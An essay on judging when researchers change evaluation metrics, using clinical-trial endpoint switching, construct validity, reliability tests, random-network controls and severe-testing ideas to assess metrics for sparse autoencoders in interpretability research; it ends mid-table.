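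Choosing a metric before the trial starts matters less than choosing it before the data arrive. Investigators in the Post-CABG trial, which compared two cholesterol-lowering regimens after heart bypass surgery, deliberately began without a primary endpoint. The outcome depended on a scan five years after each patient entered, so they had five years to define it before any results were available. Evans doesn't generally recommend this, but he accepts that the choice was independent of the data.

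ACTT-1, a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir against Covid-19, is about as clean as a change of endpoint gets. The preliminary report by Beigel (2020) and colleagues gives the dates:

- **21 February 2020:** Enrolment began. The primary outcome was the patient's condition on day 15, on a scale of severity that ended in death.
- **22 March:** The trial's statisticians proposed time to recovery instead. They didn't know which patients were receiving the drug and had seen no outcome data. The trial had enrolled 72 patients.
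- **2 April:** The investigators finalised the change, still without interim data.
- **27 April:** The monitoring board reviewed the results.

New information from outside the trial prompted the change. It suggested that Covid-19 might last longer than doctors had thought, which would make patients' condition on day 15 a poor measure. Among the 1,059 patients in the analysis, the median time to recovery was 11 days with remdesivir and 15 with placebo. Beigel and colleagues also kept the old outcome as the key secondary one, and on that measure the odds of improvement were 1.5 times as high with remdesivir. So a reader who distrusted the change could ignore it and still conclude that the drug helped.

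At the time, an outsider would have found it harder to tell when the outcome was changed. ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry, listed the old outcome until 20 April, the day after enrolment closed. The registry change still came a week before the board's review, but the March date comes from the investigators' own records.

Even a change of metric with a good external reason can mislead if someone has already acted on results from the old one. Many clinical trials check their main metric, called the primary endpoint, at intervals and stop early if the results look good. If a trial stops when one endpoint looks good by chance, any correlated endpoint probably does too, so testing the new endpoint at the usual threshold produces too many false positives. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues, 2025) shows how to correct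 the threshold. In one of its simulated trials, with a correlation of about 0.7 between the two test statistics, the new endpoint had to reach 2.09 standard errors instead of the conventional 1.96. Something similar can happen when a team trains SAE variants until the old metric looks good and then reports a related one.

Most changes of metric in medicine are less clear-cut than ACTT-1's. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They counted a change as correct reporting if the article declared it, so their figures cover only undeclared discrepancies.

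| What they counted in 67 trials | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with discrepancies that called for a correction letter | 58 (87%) |
| Primary outcomes correctly reported, of 97 specified in advance | 76% |
| Secondary outcomes correctly reported, of 818 specified in advance | 55% |
| New outcomes reported without a declaration | 365 (5.4 per trial) |
| Share of new outcomes that articles declared as new | 14% |
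| Correction letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 |

All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a guideline that requires authors to declare and explain such changes. The current version, described in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, keeps that requirement.

The counts don't show why the outcomes changed, and Goldacre and colleagues deliberately made no comment on motives. They cite a review of earlier research in which eight studies looked at how switching affected statistical significance, and it favoured significant results in half the trials. The counts do show that silent switching was common even where investigators had to register their outcomes and journals had promised to check. Interpretability researchers don't have to register their outcomes, so anyone counting their silent switches would often have nothing to compare the published metrics with.

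### How to date a metric

A metric can be chosen before some results and after others. If a defender of SAEs proposed a metric the month after AxBench appeared, it came too late for AxBench and for anything that reuses AxBench's outputs, but it came before the results of an experiment on a new model the following year. So the first step is to find the date when the people who chose the metric first saw a relevant result, including preliminary plots and other people's papers. That date is usually long before they published their own paper.

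The next step is to find the oldest dated record of the metric. Goldacre and colleagues searched in a sensible order. They first looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a later one with a change log that let them reconstruct the original. If there was none, they used the registry's archive to recover the last entry from before the trial started. Interpretability records are more varied, and the table ranks them by how well an outsider can check them.

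| Record | What an outsider can check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier paper | A journal or preprint server holds the text and its date | The authors may have added the metric in a later version |
| Public post | The site shows a date, and a web archive may hold a copy from the time | The author can edit the post |
| Code commit | A public repository shows code that computes the metric | The date comes from the author's computer, and the author can alter it |
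| Grant text | The funder has a dated copy and may release it | The text is often confidential and vague about metrics |
| Private message | Only the people in the conversation can confirm it | The author decides which messages to show |

The ranking covers only how well each record establishes the date. A grant text may be better evidence of what the researchers cared about than a commit, which shows only that somebody wrote the code. Weak records are also stronger together. A commit date is more believable if another person copied the repository that week, and a private message is more believable if it was sent to a critic. Researchers' accounts of what they used to think, such as Samuel Marks's record of his earlier views on SAEs, also need to be checked against other records.

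A genuine plan can look like an excuse if it is made public only after the metric changes. ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart trial, changed its primary endpoint on the public registry in January 2018, eleven months before its estimated completion. The old endpoint combined cardiovascular death and heart attack, and the new one added three more kinds of event. The full 2012 protocol allowed an independent panel to change the endpoint if the two groups together had fewer events than expected, but it appeared on the registry only in February 2018. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* describes this history and still treats the change as a problem. The 2012 rule is reasonable evidence that the change was not improvised, but it would have been more convincing if outsiders could have read it in 2012.

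The old record also has to describe the metric precisely enough to exclude the alternatives. Evans gives the example of a protocol that names "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells, as its endpoint. That could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, a doubling, or a rise of at least 50 cells. Investigators could try all four and report the best. "Steering quality" is at least as vague. Arad and colleagues used the same three ratings as AxBench but a more generous formula, because they averaged their ratings before taking the harmonic mean. An old post that says only that steering quality matters shows an early interest in steering, but not which metric had been chosen.

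### When the metric is old but had no priority

Sometimes a metric was recorded early and precisely, but as one of several, and nobody had said it would decide the outcome. Moving it from an appendix to the abstract after seeing the results is still a late choice. In the Physicians' Health Study, the monitoring committee recommended stopping the aspirin trial because a benefit for total mortality, the primary endpoint, looked unlikely. The investigators had also tracked heart attacks, and there was evidence that aspirin prevented them. According to Evans, the US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve aspirin for that use because heart attacks were not the prespecified primary endpoint.

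That rule is strict, and readers of interpretability papers can use a more graded one. They can count the metrics that had equal standing before the results and divide the significance threshold by that number. If the promoted metric was one of seven, a success at the 0.05 level is weak evidence, since a useless method would pass at least one of seven independent metrics about 30% of the time. A success at 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007, would survive the correction, and it would hardly matter that the metric wasn't chosen in advance. The paper should report the other six scores next to the promoted one.

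Researchers can split the significance level unequally between an old metric and a new one. When the organisers of CAPRICORN, a trial of a heart drug, learned that fewer patients were dying than expected, they added a new primary endpoint that combined deaths with hospital admissions. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* describes how they gave 0.045 of the usual 0.05 to the new endpoint and kept 0.005 for the old one, which counted only deaths. An interpretability team could do the same with a metric it has come to prefer, as long as it sets the split before the next results arrive.

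If the records don't show when the metric was chosen, it is safest to assume it was chosen after the results and test it again. Evans allows investigators in a very large trial to choose an endpoint using the first part of the trial's data, provided they test it only on the second part. In medicine that can take years and thousands of patients. An interpretability team can often do it in days, by writing down the metric and the pass mark and then scoring the SAE and its baselines on concepts or models that nobody has tried. When a new test is that quick, readers have some reason to be suspicious of a team that argues about its original intentions instead.

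## Does an independent argument tie the new metric to the capability?

If a metric was chosen before the experiment, nobody picked it to suit the result, but it may still measure the wrong thing. A team could commit to reconstruction error five years before an experiment and still learn little about whether its SAE finds the concepts a model uses. So anyone who proposes a new metric also needs an argument that connects it to the capability and doesn't rely on the new score.

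Psychologists have long made such arguments because they measure constructs such as reasoning and anxiety. Their goal is construct validity, the degree to which evidence and argument support interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct.

### What psychologists expect of a test

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe, as Freiesleben (2026) explains in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of relations a nomological network. For instance, people who reason well should be good at continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms, and they should also tend to have good working memory. Researchers write down the relations they expect and check whether test scores follow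 them.

A researcher could do the same for an SAE's dog latent. If it represents dogs, it should be active on "puppy" and "spaniel" as well as "dog". Turning it up should make the model write about dogs, and deleting it should hurt the model's answers about dogs but not about tax. An untrained network shouldn't have such a latent.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added in 1959 that a test should agree with other tests of the same trait but not too closely with tests of different traits. They also warned that two tests can agree just because they use the same method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual types of validity, and the table applies them to a score for steering.

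| Type | Requirement | Example for a steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a sensible test of the construct | The judge reads answers that the steered model wrote |
| Content | The tasks cover every important part of the construct | The concepts include broad ideas as well as single words |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same construct | Human readers agree with the judge |
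| Discriminant | Scores don't simply follow something else | Longer answers don't score higher just for being longer |
| Criterion | Scores agree with an outcome that people care about | Users get the subject they wanted more often with high-scoring SAEs |
| Ecological | The test resembles the setting where people will use the method | The instructions come from real users |

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this framework to research on algorithmic fairness in 2021, and others have since applied it to language models. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53% of the papers presenting them offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a failure of discriminant validity. When researchers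 use standard statistical methods to extract a general "capability" from many benchmark scores, the result is often little more than a proxy for model size.

### Does validity belong to the score or to its interpretation?

Psychologists disagree about whether validity belongs to a test or to the interpretation of its scores. Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, held that it belongs to the interpretation, so anyone who draws a conclusion from a score has to defend each inference that leads from one to the other. Denny Borsboom and colleagues objected in 2004 with a much simpler account, in which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. On their account, a thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes the height of the mercury, however people use the reading.

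Someone who accepts Messick and Kane's view will ask a defender of SAEs which conclusion the new score supports, because a score can support some conclusions and not others. For example, AxBench's concept rating can help to check a latent's label but can't show useful control.

On Borsboom's view, the attribute a metric measures must exist, and a better SAE must score higher because it is better. The first requirement is hard to establish for SAEs because researchers don't agree that a language model has a definite set of "true features". If there is no such set, no metric can measure how many true features an SAE found.

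Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach for the capabilities of language models. He thinks Borsboom's requirement is too strong, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. He also thinks Messick and Kane offer too little help in working out what the construct is. Borsboom objects that the relations in a nomological network rarely pin down a psychological term. Freiesleben answers that researchers can easily give one model many benchmarks, whereas psychologists struggle to give the same people many tests.

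Borsboom's requirement is easier to apply to interpretability metrics than to reasoning, because researchers can create or remove the attribute being measured. They can randomise a network so that it has learned nothing, or generate artificial activations from a known list of features, and then check whether the score changes. It is fair to expect a defender who changes metrics to run this kind of check as well as explain what the new score means.

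### Reliability

A test can't measure much if its score changes when nothing else has changed. SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, includes TPP and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), the two deletion tests that did badly in Chanin's audit. To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with a different random seed, which determines random choices such as which examples to draw. Any spread in the results is noise.

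| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Sparse probing is the linear probe limited to a few latents. The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs that can be detected with 95% confidence from one run on each. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of one score. Because that standard deviation is estimated from only five runs, the 95% multiplier is 2.78, which makes the gap about 3.93 times the standard deviation of one score. For TPP with 50 latents, that is nearly as large as the average score, so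 a single comparison on that metric would mostly measure noise.

Rerunning a test on one SAE still understates the problem, because training is random too. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three training seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants clearly better than chance, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On nine metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. If a team had trained each variant once and announced the best one, its choice would have depended mostly on the seed.

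van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied whether an individual latent keeps its automated interpretability score. They aimed for about 250 latents per experiment on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one thing at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

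ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

If each latent gets the same score every time it is scored, the variance within a latent is 0 and the ICC is 1. If the differences between latents are all noise, the ICC is about 0, and the estimate can fall slightly below 0 by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor.

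They tested four versions of the score. In simulation, the judge predicts how active the latent is on each piece of text. In detection, it judges whole sequences. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked words are the right ones. Purity measures whether the strongest activations all fit the described concept. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
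|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The row for the draw of examples is the most worrying, because the draw is arbitrary. On every version except fuzzing, the ten best latents under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Values were also low when the collection of texts changed. Differences in content may explain some of this, since a latent for computer code may really behave differently on Wikipedia, but they don't explain why scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

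Chanin's automated interpretability score, by contrast, barely moved between runs because it averages over many latents, so errors on individual latents largely cancel. van der Ben and colleagues also found fairly stable averages, with mean detection on Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. So a claim that an SAE's latents are easy to describe on average can be repeatable even if a claim that one particular latent is the best isn't. A defender who switches from an average to a few impressive latents is using a much less reliable measure.

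A test with small errors can still have a low ICC if all the latents are about equally easy to describe, because the errors will be large relative to the differences between latents. This may also partly explain why the metrics in Chanin's audit distinguished very different SAEs but did poorly on similar ones.

Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the choices of method together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE design did, for every version of the score and on both models. That comparison favours their conclusion because it weighs four sources of variance combined against one. Still, for detection on Apertus, the collection of texts alone accounted for 50% of the variance and the SAE design for 11%. If a defender compares a new SAE's score with a number from someone else's paper, much of the gap may come from differences between the test procedures.

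### What a random network scores

A metric has to be reliable, but it also has to respond to the construct it is meant to measure. The number of letters in a latent's description, for example, is perfectly reliable but gives no information about the model. A good test of this second requirement is to apply the metric to a network that has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the original embeddings, the numbers that represent each piece of text as it enters the model, and randomised the rest. The third version was the model before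 training. As a control, they used the trained model but gave every word a new random embedding each time it appeared, so the input carried no consistent information.

They took 100 latents from each SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and test the descriptions. The control scored near chance on fuzzing. The random networks scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. The gap between random and trained networks was wider for small models, and for the largest model their results overlapped.

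A random network scrambles its input, but its activations still carry information about which word came in. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is active only on the word "dog", and the description "the word dog" predicts that latent's activity almost perfectly.

Defenders of SAEs made roughly this reply when the result appeared. They argued that the procedure for writing and scoring descriptions partly explains the result, because single-word latents are the easiest to describe and SAEs on random networks have plenty of them. Evidence from Heap and colleagues supports the reply. They measured the entropy of each latent's activity over different words, which is low if the latent responds to one word and high if it responds to many. In the trained models entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there were more abstract, while in the random networks it tended to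 stay low. They say they aren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from a trained model. They also cite earlier work in which explanation scores did separate trained from random networks, though those networks had only one layer.

The reply defends SAEs well, but not the score. If single-word latents score well whether or not the network has learned anything, a high average was never strong evidence that the network had learned concepts. The score may still support the narrower conclusion that people can describe the latents.

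Entropy isn't an adequate replacement on its own. It was consistently high in the control, so a researcher who treated it as a measure of abstractness would conclude that noise had produced very abstract latents. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly. A researcher would need at least both metrics, the explanation score to detect the noise and entropy to detect the random weights.

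*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a general case for such tests. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. The 2025 paper proposes that researchers routinely apply the same method to the real network and to *B* randomised copies. If the real network beats all the copies, the p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

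A statistically significant difference can still be small. If the real network scores 0.90 and every random copy scores 0.89, the result is significant, but almost none of the score is due to learning. Different random copies also test different things. Keeping the embeddings and randomising everything else shows how much of the result was already in the embeddings, while resetting a single block tests a claim about that block.

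The salmon paper concedes that its framework lets researchers choose a task on which their preferred explanation does best, as long as they report the choice.

### Tests with known features

Researchers can use random networks to measure what an SAE scores when there is nothing learned to find. With artificial data, they know exactly what the SAE should find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point by adding about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs with the correct number of total latents and of latents active at a time.

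In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs had an explained variance of about 71%, meaning that their reconstruction error was 29% of the variance in the data. But the design called TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%. A feature counted as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction.

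The SAEs found almost only the most common features. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for a little over half of all the activity in the data, so an SAE can reconstruct a lot while missing nearly all the features. Frequency probably isn't the whole explanation, because when all the features were equally common, three SAE designs still explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the features (3 out of 3,200 for one design). TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so it is hard to blame SAEs in general, but the other three designs' results are strong evidence against explained variance as a measure of success.

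Korznikov and colleagues say that more realistic data would only make the task harder. That seems plausible, but the recovery rate may depend a good deal on the data's design. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test in which features are correlated and some are special cases of others. Good reconstruction didn't guarantee good latents there either. One design, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping features without learning the features themselves. But when Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, the average cosine similarity between latents and their matching features was between 0.56 and 0.79, where 1 means an identical direction. This measure isn't directly comparable to the recovery rate, but these SAEs don't look like near-total failures.

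Chanin used the artificial data to test the metrics themselves, and included a perfect SAE built from the true features. SCR at its standard setting gave the perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP at its standard setting had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with how well the SAEs matched the true features. The correlation was 0.42 on features that the SAEs were too small to represent, where there should have been none.

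Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of up to 0.87, but scores near the maximum can't be used to tell which SAE is better. At one standard setting, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, including SAEs of quite different quality. Automated interpretability can't be tested this way, because artificial features have no meaning for a description to capture.

On real models, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with SAEs that had parts fixed at random values. The main scores were close: 0.87 for the partly random SAEs against 0.90 for the normal ones on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering the others.

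Most of the close matches come from the mildest restriction, though. In that version, the decoder's directions start at random but can move as long as their cosine similarity with the starting point stays at or above 0.8, which allows a rotation of about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to the dog direction can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, which is hardly random. The encoder also learns as usual. With a fully fixed decoder, causal editing fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 at the higher activity levels, where normal SAEs got 0.72 to 0.74. So causal editing does seem to detect something about learned directions.

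Sparse probing is harder to defend. An SAE with a fully random encoder still scored 0.65, compared with 0.70 for a normal SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. They present these results as criticism of the metrics, not as a verdict on SAEs.

### Criterion validity and weak correlations

A metric that fails these tests might still be useful if it predicts something people want. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels, and compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with its steering score on AxBench's scale.

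They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is the share of SAE pairs in which the same SAE scores higher on both interpretability and steering, minus the share in which each SAE scores higher on one. They found a τ of 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of that agreement may come from sparsity, much as a model's size can drive all its benchmark scores. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average τ fell to 0.17, and its interval included 0. Across the sparsity groups, τ ranged from 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs to −0.22 for those with about 520 active latents, though each group had only 15 SAEs.

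They then kept only latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next word. Steering improved a great deal, but τ fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from 0. They conclude that interpretability and usefulness diverge most among the best steering latents. The comparison doesn't quite show that. The steering score now came from a few selected latents, but the interpretability score still described the whole SAE, so the selected latents might be perfectly interpretable.

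Before anyone calls a metric invalid because of a weak correlation, they should check how much of the weakness is noise. Random error in either score pulls the observed correlation towards 0, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between interpretability and steering is 0.8, and the two scores have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.54, or 0.59. A reader who squares it would conclude that one score accounts for 35% of the variation in the other, when the true figure is 64%.

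Detection scores for individual latents on Apertus had a reliability of about 0.07 when only the draw of examples changed. Even if interpretability and steering were perfectly correlated and the steering score had no error, the observed correlation between the two scores would be only √0.07, or about 0.26.

Wang and colleagues used averages for whole SAEs, which are more reliable. The formula also applies to Pearson's correlation and not to Kendall's τ, so 0.298 has to be converted first. If both scores follow a bell curve, a τ of 0.298 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.45. With the invented reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the true correlation would then be about 0.61, which is no longer weak. The same steps turn the τ of 0.08 found after selection into about 0.18, so noise of that size can't explain why that correlation is weak.

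Attenuation is a convenient excuse for a low correlation, so a defender who relies on it should measure the reliabilities, which mostly takes some reruns. The corrected correlation also doesn't measure how useful the score is in practice, because a safety team that picks an SAE by its actual score gets only the benefit of the observed correlation. And the formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. Language models judge both interpretability and steering, and if the judges share a preference, perhaps for concrete concepts, the observed correlation could be too high. Campbell and Fiske warned about this problem with tests that use the same method.

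### What makes an argument independent

An argument for a new metric is independent if someone could have made it without knowing which metric favours the method, so it can't cite the favourable result. For example, it is circular to argue that probing is the better test because SAEs do well on it. The fact that TPP scores get worse as an SAE trains can support an independent argument, because it would be just as true if SAEs had excellent TPP scores.

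The argument should also count against results its author would like to keep. Anyone who rejects TPP because of Chanin's audit has to give up the favorable results from TPP as well, including the 2024 report that it separated an older SAE design from two newer ones. Relying on the random-network result means giving up more. A defender who uses it to explain away a low explanation score also has to discount all the high explanation scores in earlier SAE papers, which were a large part of the reason for taking SAEs seriously. If the defender's paper still cites those high scores in its introduction, the argument isn't independent.

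The new metric has to pass the checks that the old one failed. Suppose a team drops TPP in favour of sparse probing on 113 datasets. That metric barely changes between runs, and with one or five latents it was among the seven metrics that could distinguish similar SAEs. On artificial data, a simpler form of sparse probing tracked the true features well. The 113-dataset version is also based on one of the 2025 comparisons that SAEs lost, so the team is unlikely to have been looking for an easier test. Switching to the "cause" part of the causal-editing test would have gained the team little, because each training seed produced a different winner there, as with TPP at several settings.

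The independent check has to address the specific complaint about the old metric. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that explanation scores mix up the quality of the latent with the quality of the process that describes it. It proposes metrics that need no written description and compares them with human judgements, which is evidence of convergent validity. This is a good answer to the complaint that scores depend on the describing model. It probably doesn't help with the complaint about random networks, because a latent that is active only on the word "dog" is easy to recognise with or without a description.

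Critics of SAEs have to meet the same standard. If they cite the random-network result to dismiss a high explanation score, they can't use a low score as evidence that an SAE has failed to find what the model learned.

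## Would failure under the new metric be accepted?

A team can choose its metric early, argue for it well and still learn nothing from a good score, because a useless SAE would have scored well too. Suppose the team says its SAE succeeds if at least one of its 16,384 latents detects dogs. If each latent of a useless SAE has an independent one in a thousand chance of appearing to detect dogs, the chance that the useless SAE fails is 0.999¹⁶³⁸⁴, or about one in 13 million.

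If working and useless SAEs pass a test equally often, a reader who was 30% confident that an SAE works should still be 30% confident after it passes. So anyone who proposes a new metric should be able to say which score would count as failure.

### How likely was a false claim to fail?

Deborah Mayo, the philosopher who defended the astronomers of 1919, has built a general account of evidence on this idea. Mayo (2026), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions that data must meet to support a hypothesis:

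1. The hypothesis agrees with the data.
2. If the hypothesis were false, it would very probably not have passed the test so well.

The probability in the second condition is the severity of the test that the hypothesis passed.

Suppose an SAE gets an explanation score of 0.85, which agrees with the claim that its latents reflect what a language model learned. To estimate the severity of this test, a researcher can train SAEs on randomised copies of the model, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes. If the SAEs for 18 of 20 copies also reach 0.85, a false claim would have failed only about 10% of the time, so the severity is about 0.1. If none do, the severity is high, at least against the possibility that training made no difference.

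The claim can be false in other ways. In an example Mayo discusses, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black but is poor evidence that 90% of swans are white, since it leaves nearly every other percentage open. Similarly, an SAE that beats every random copy may still have latents that mostly track single words.

Some Bayesians reject the second condition. They hold that once the data are in, the only relevant question is how probable those data are under each hypothesis, so it doesn't matter whether anyone thought of the hypothesis beforehand. Mayo answers that someone who has seen the data can always construct a hypothesis that fits them better. For a change of metric, the disagreement has little practical effect, because a Bayesian can treat the team's announcement of a success as the data and ask how likely a team with a useless method was to announce one.

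### Progressive and degenerating changes

Severity applies to one test at a time, but the dispute over SAEs involves many tests over several years, and defenders adjust their position between them. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge the whole sequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he held that a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members won't give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise when a prediction fails. For SAEs, the core is roughly that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations, with only a few active at once. The belt includes assumptions about how large an SAE has to be, how to choose latents and what each benchmark measures.

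Lakatos allowed researchers to protect a programme's core, but he distinguished good revisions from bad ones. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts novel facts that the previous one didn't. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions turn out to be true. A programme that fails either test is degenerating. At first he called a fact novel only if it was unknown and neither rival programmes nor conventional wisdom predicted it. He later also counted known facts as novel if nobody had devised the core to explain them.

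A recent theory of SAE features looks progressive by this standard. Researchers had commonly thought that an SAE's latents were unstable and split into narrower ones as SAEs grew. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has "atomic" features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, larger SAEs should keep many of the features that small ones find, SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common in both, and a large enough SAE should find both a parent feature and its children (dogs and spaniels, say). All three predictions held for SAEs of sizes 512 to 131,072 on two large embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. The first prediction contradicts the conventional view, so testing it put the theory at real risk. The results don't show that SAEs are good for steering,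 or that the theory holds for chat models.

Suppose SAEs lose on a benchmark, and a defender replies that the benchmark used concepts the model doesn't represent. The reply is degenerating if the only evidence for it is that the SAEs lost, because it would explain the next loss equally well. It becomes progressive if the defender adds a way to identify the concepts the model does represent, predicts that SAEs will win on those, and turns out to be right.

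Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a related check. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would improve the quantity

log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation

Suppose a defender of the claim that SAEs steer well adds the exception "except for broad concepts in early layers". If the exception takes 10 bits to state but makes the known results only eight times as probable, it improves the fit by just 3 bits and isn't worth adding. A real calculation would depend heavily on how one measures complexity, so this is more a way of thinking about exceptions than a formula.

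Lakatos also described a kind of degeneration that is easy to mistake for progress, in which researchers solve one problem after another, but only problems they created while working on the original one. SAE research is open to this criticism if its successes are mainly repairs to SAEs. A training method that prevents latents from splitting is an achievement, but it brings researchers closer to detecting deception only if splitting was hindering detection.

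### A verdict that comes too late

Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so his verdicts are hard to use while a dispute is still going on. In 1974, with his encouragement, Peter Urbach argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that later generations scored far higher than earlier ones, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

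Similarly, interpretability researchers may have abandoned neurons too early. They turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread this evidence, though he calls his view a working hypothesis. When he and others first studied the image model InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a version with the same size and training data but ordinary improvements to the architecture. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, make a similar case for language models.

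Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, turned the problem into a dilemma. If Lakatos's criterion requires scientists to abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered. If it requires nothing of them, it is hardly different from "anything goes". Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not giving advice. The encyclopedia entry describes the dilemma as still unsolved.

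But Lakatos did impose one duty on people who stay with a degenerating programme. They have to admit its failures, including false predictions and a lack of new predictions. An SAE team can reasonably carry on after a bad result, as long as its next paper still reports that result as a failure. A reader can check this without hindsight. The severity of a test doesn't depend on the programme's future either, so a reader can judge the latest claim for SAEs without knowing whether SAEs will matter in ten years.

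### Signs that an outsider can check

Asking defenders whether they would accept failure isn't much use, since most will sincerely say yes. Karl Popper, whose work Lakatos and Mayo both developed, wanted scientists to sincerely try to refute their theories. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) points out that he didn't mean a psychological state, and that sincerely trying to find flaws isn't enough. Five things in the written record are better evidence than defenders' answers.

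| Sign | What a team might write | How it can be empty |
|---|---|---|
| Failing score | "Below 0.5, we count this as a failure" | A useless method would score 0.6 |
| Named baseline | "Difference in means, on the same concepts" | The baseline is known to be weak |
| Deadline or number of attempts | "Three SAE designs, by the end of June" | Earlier attempts don't count |
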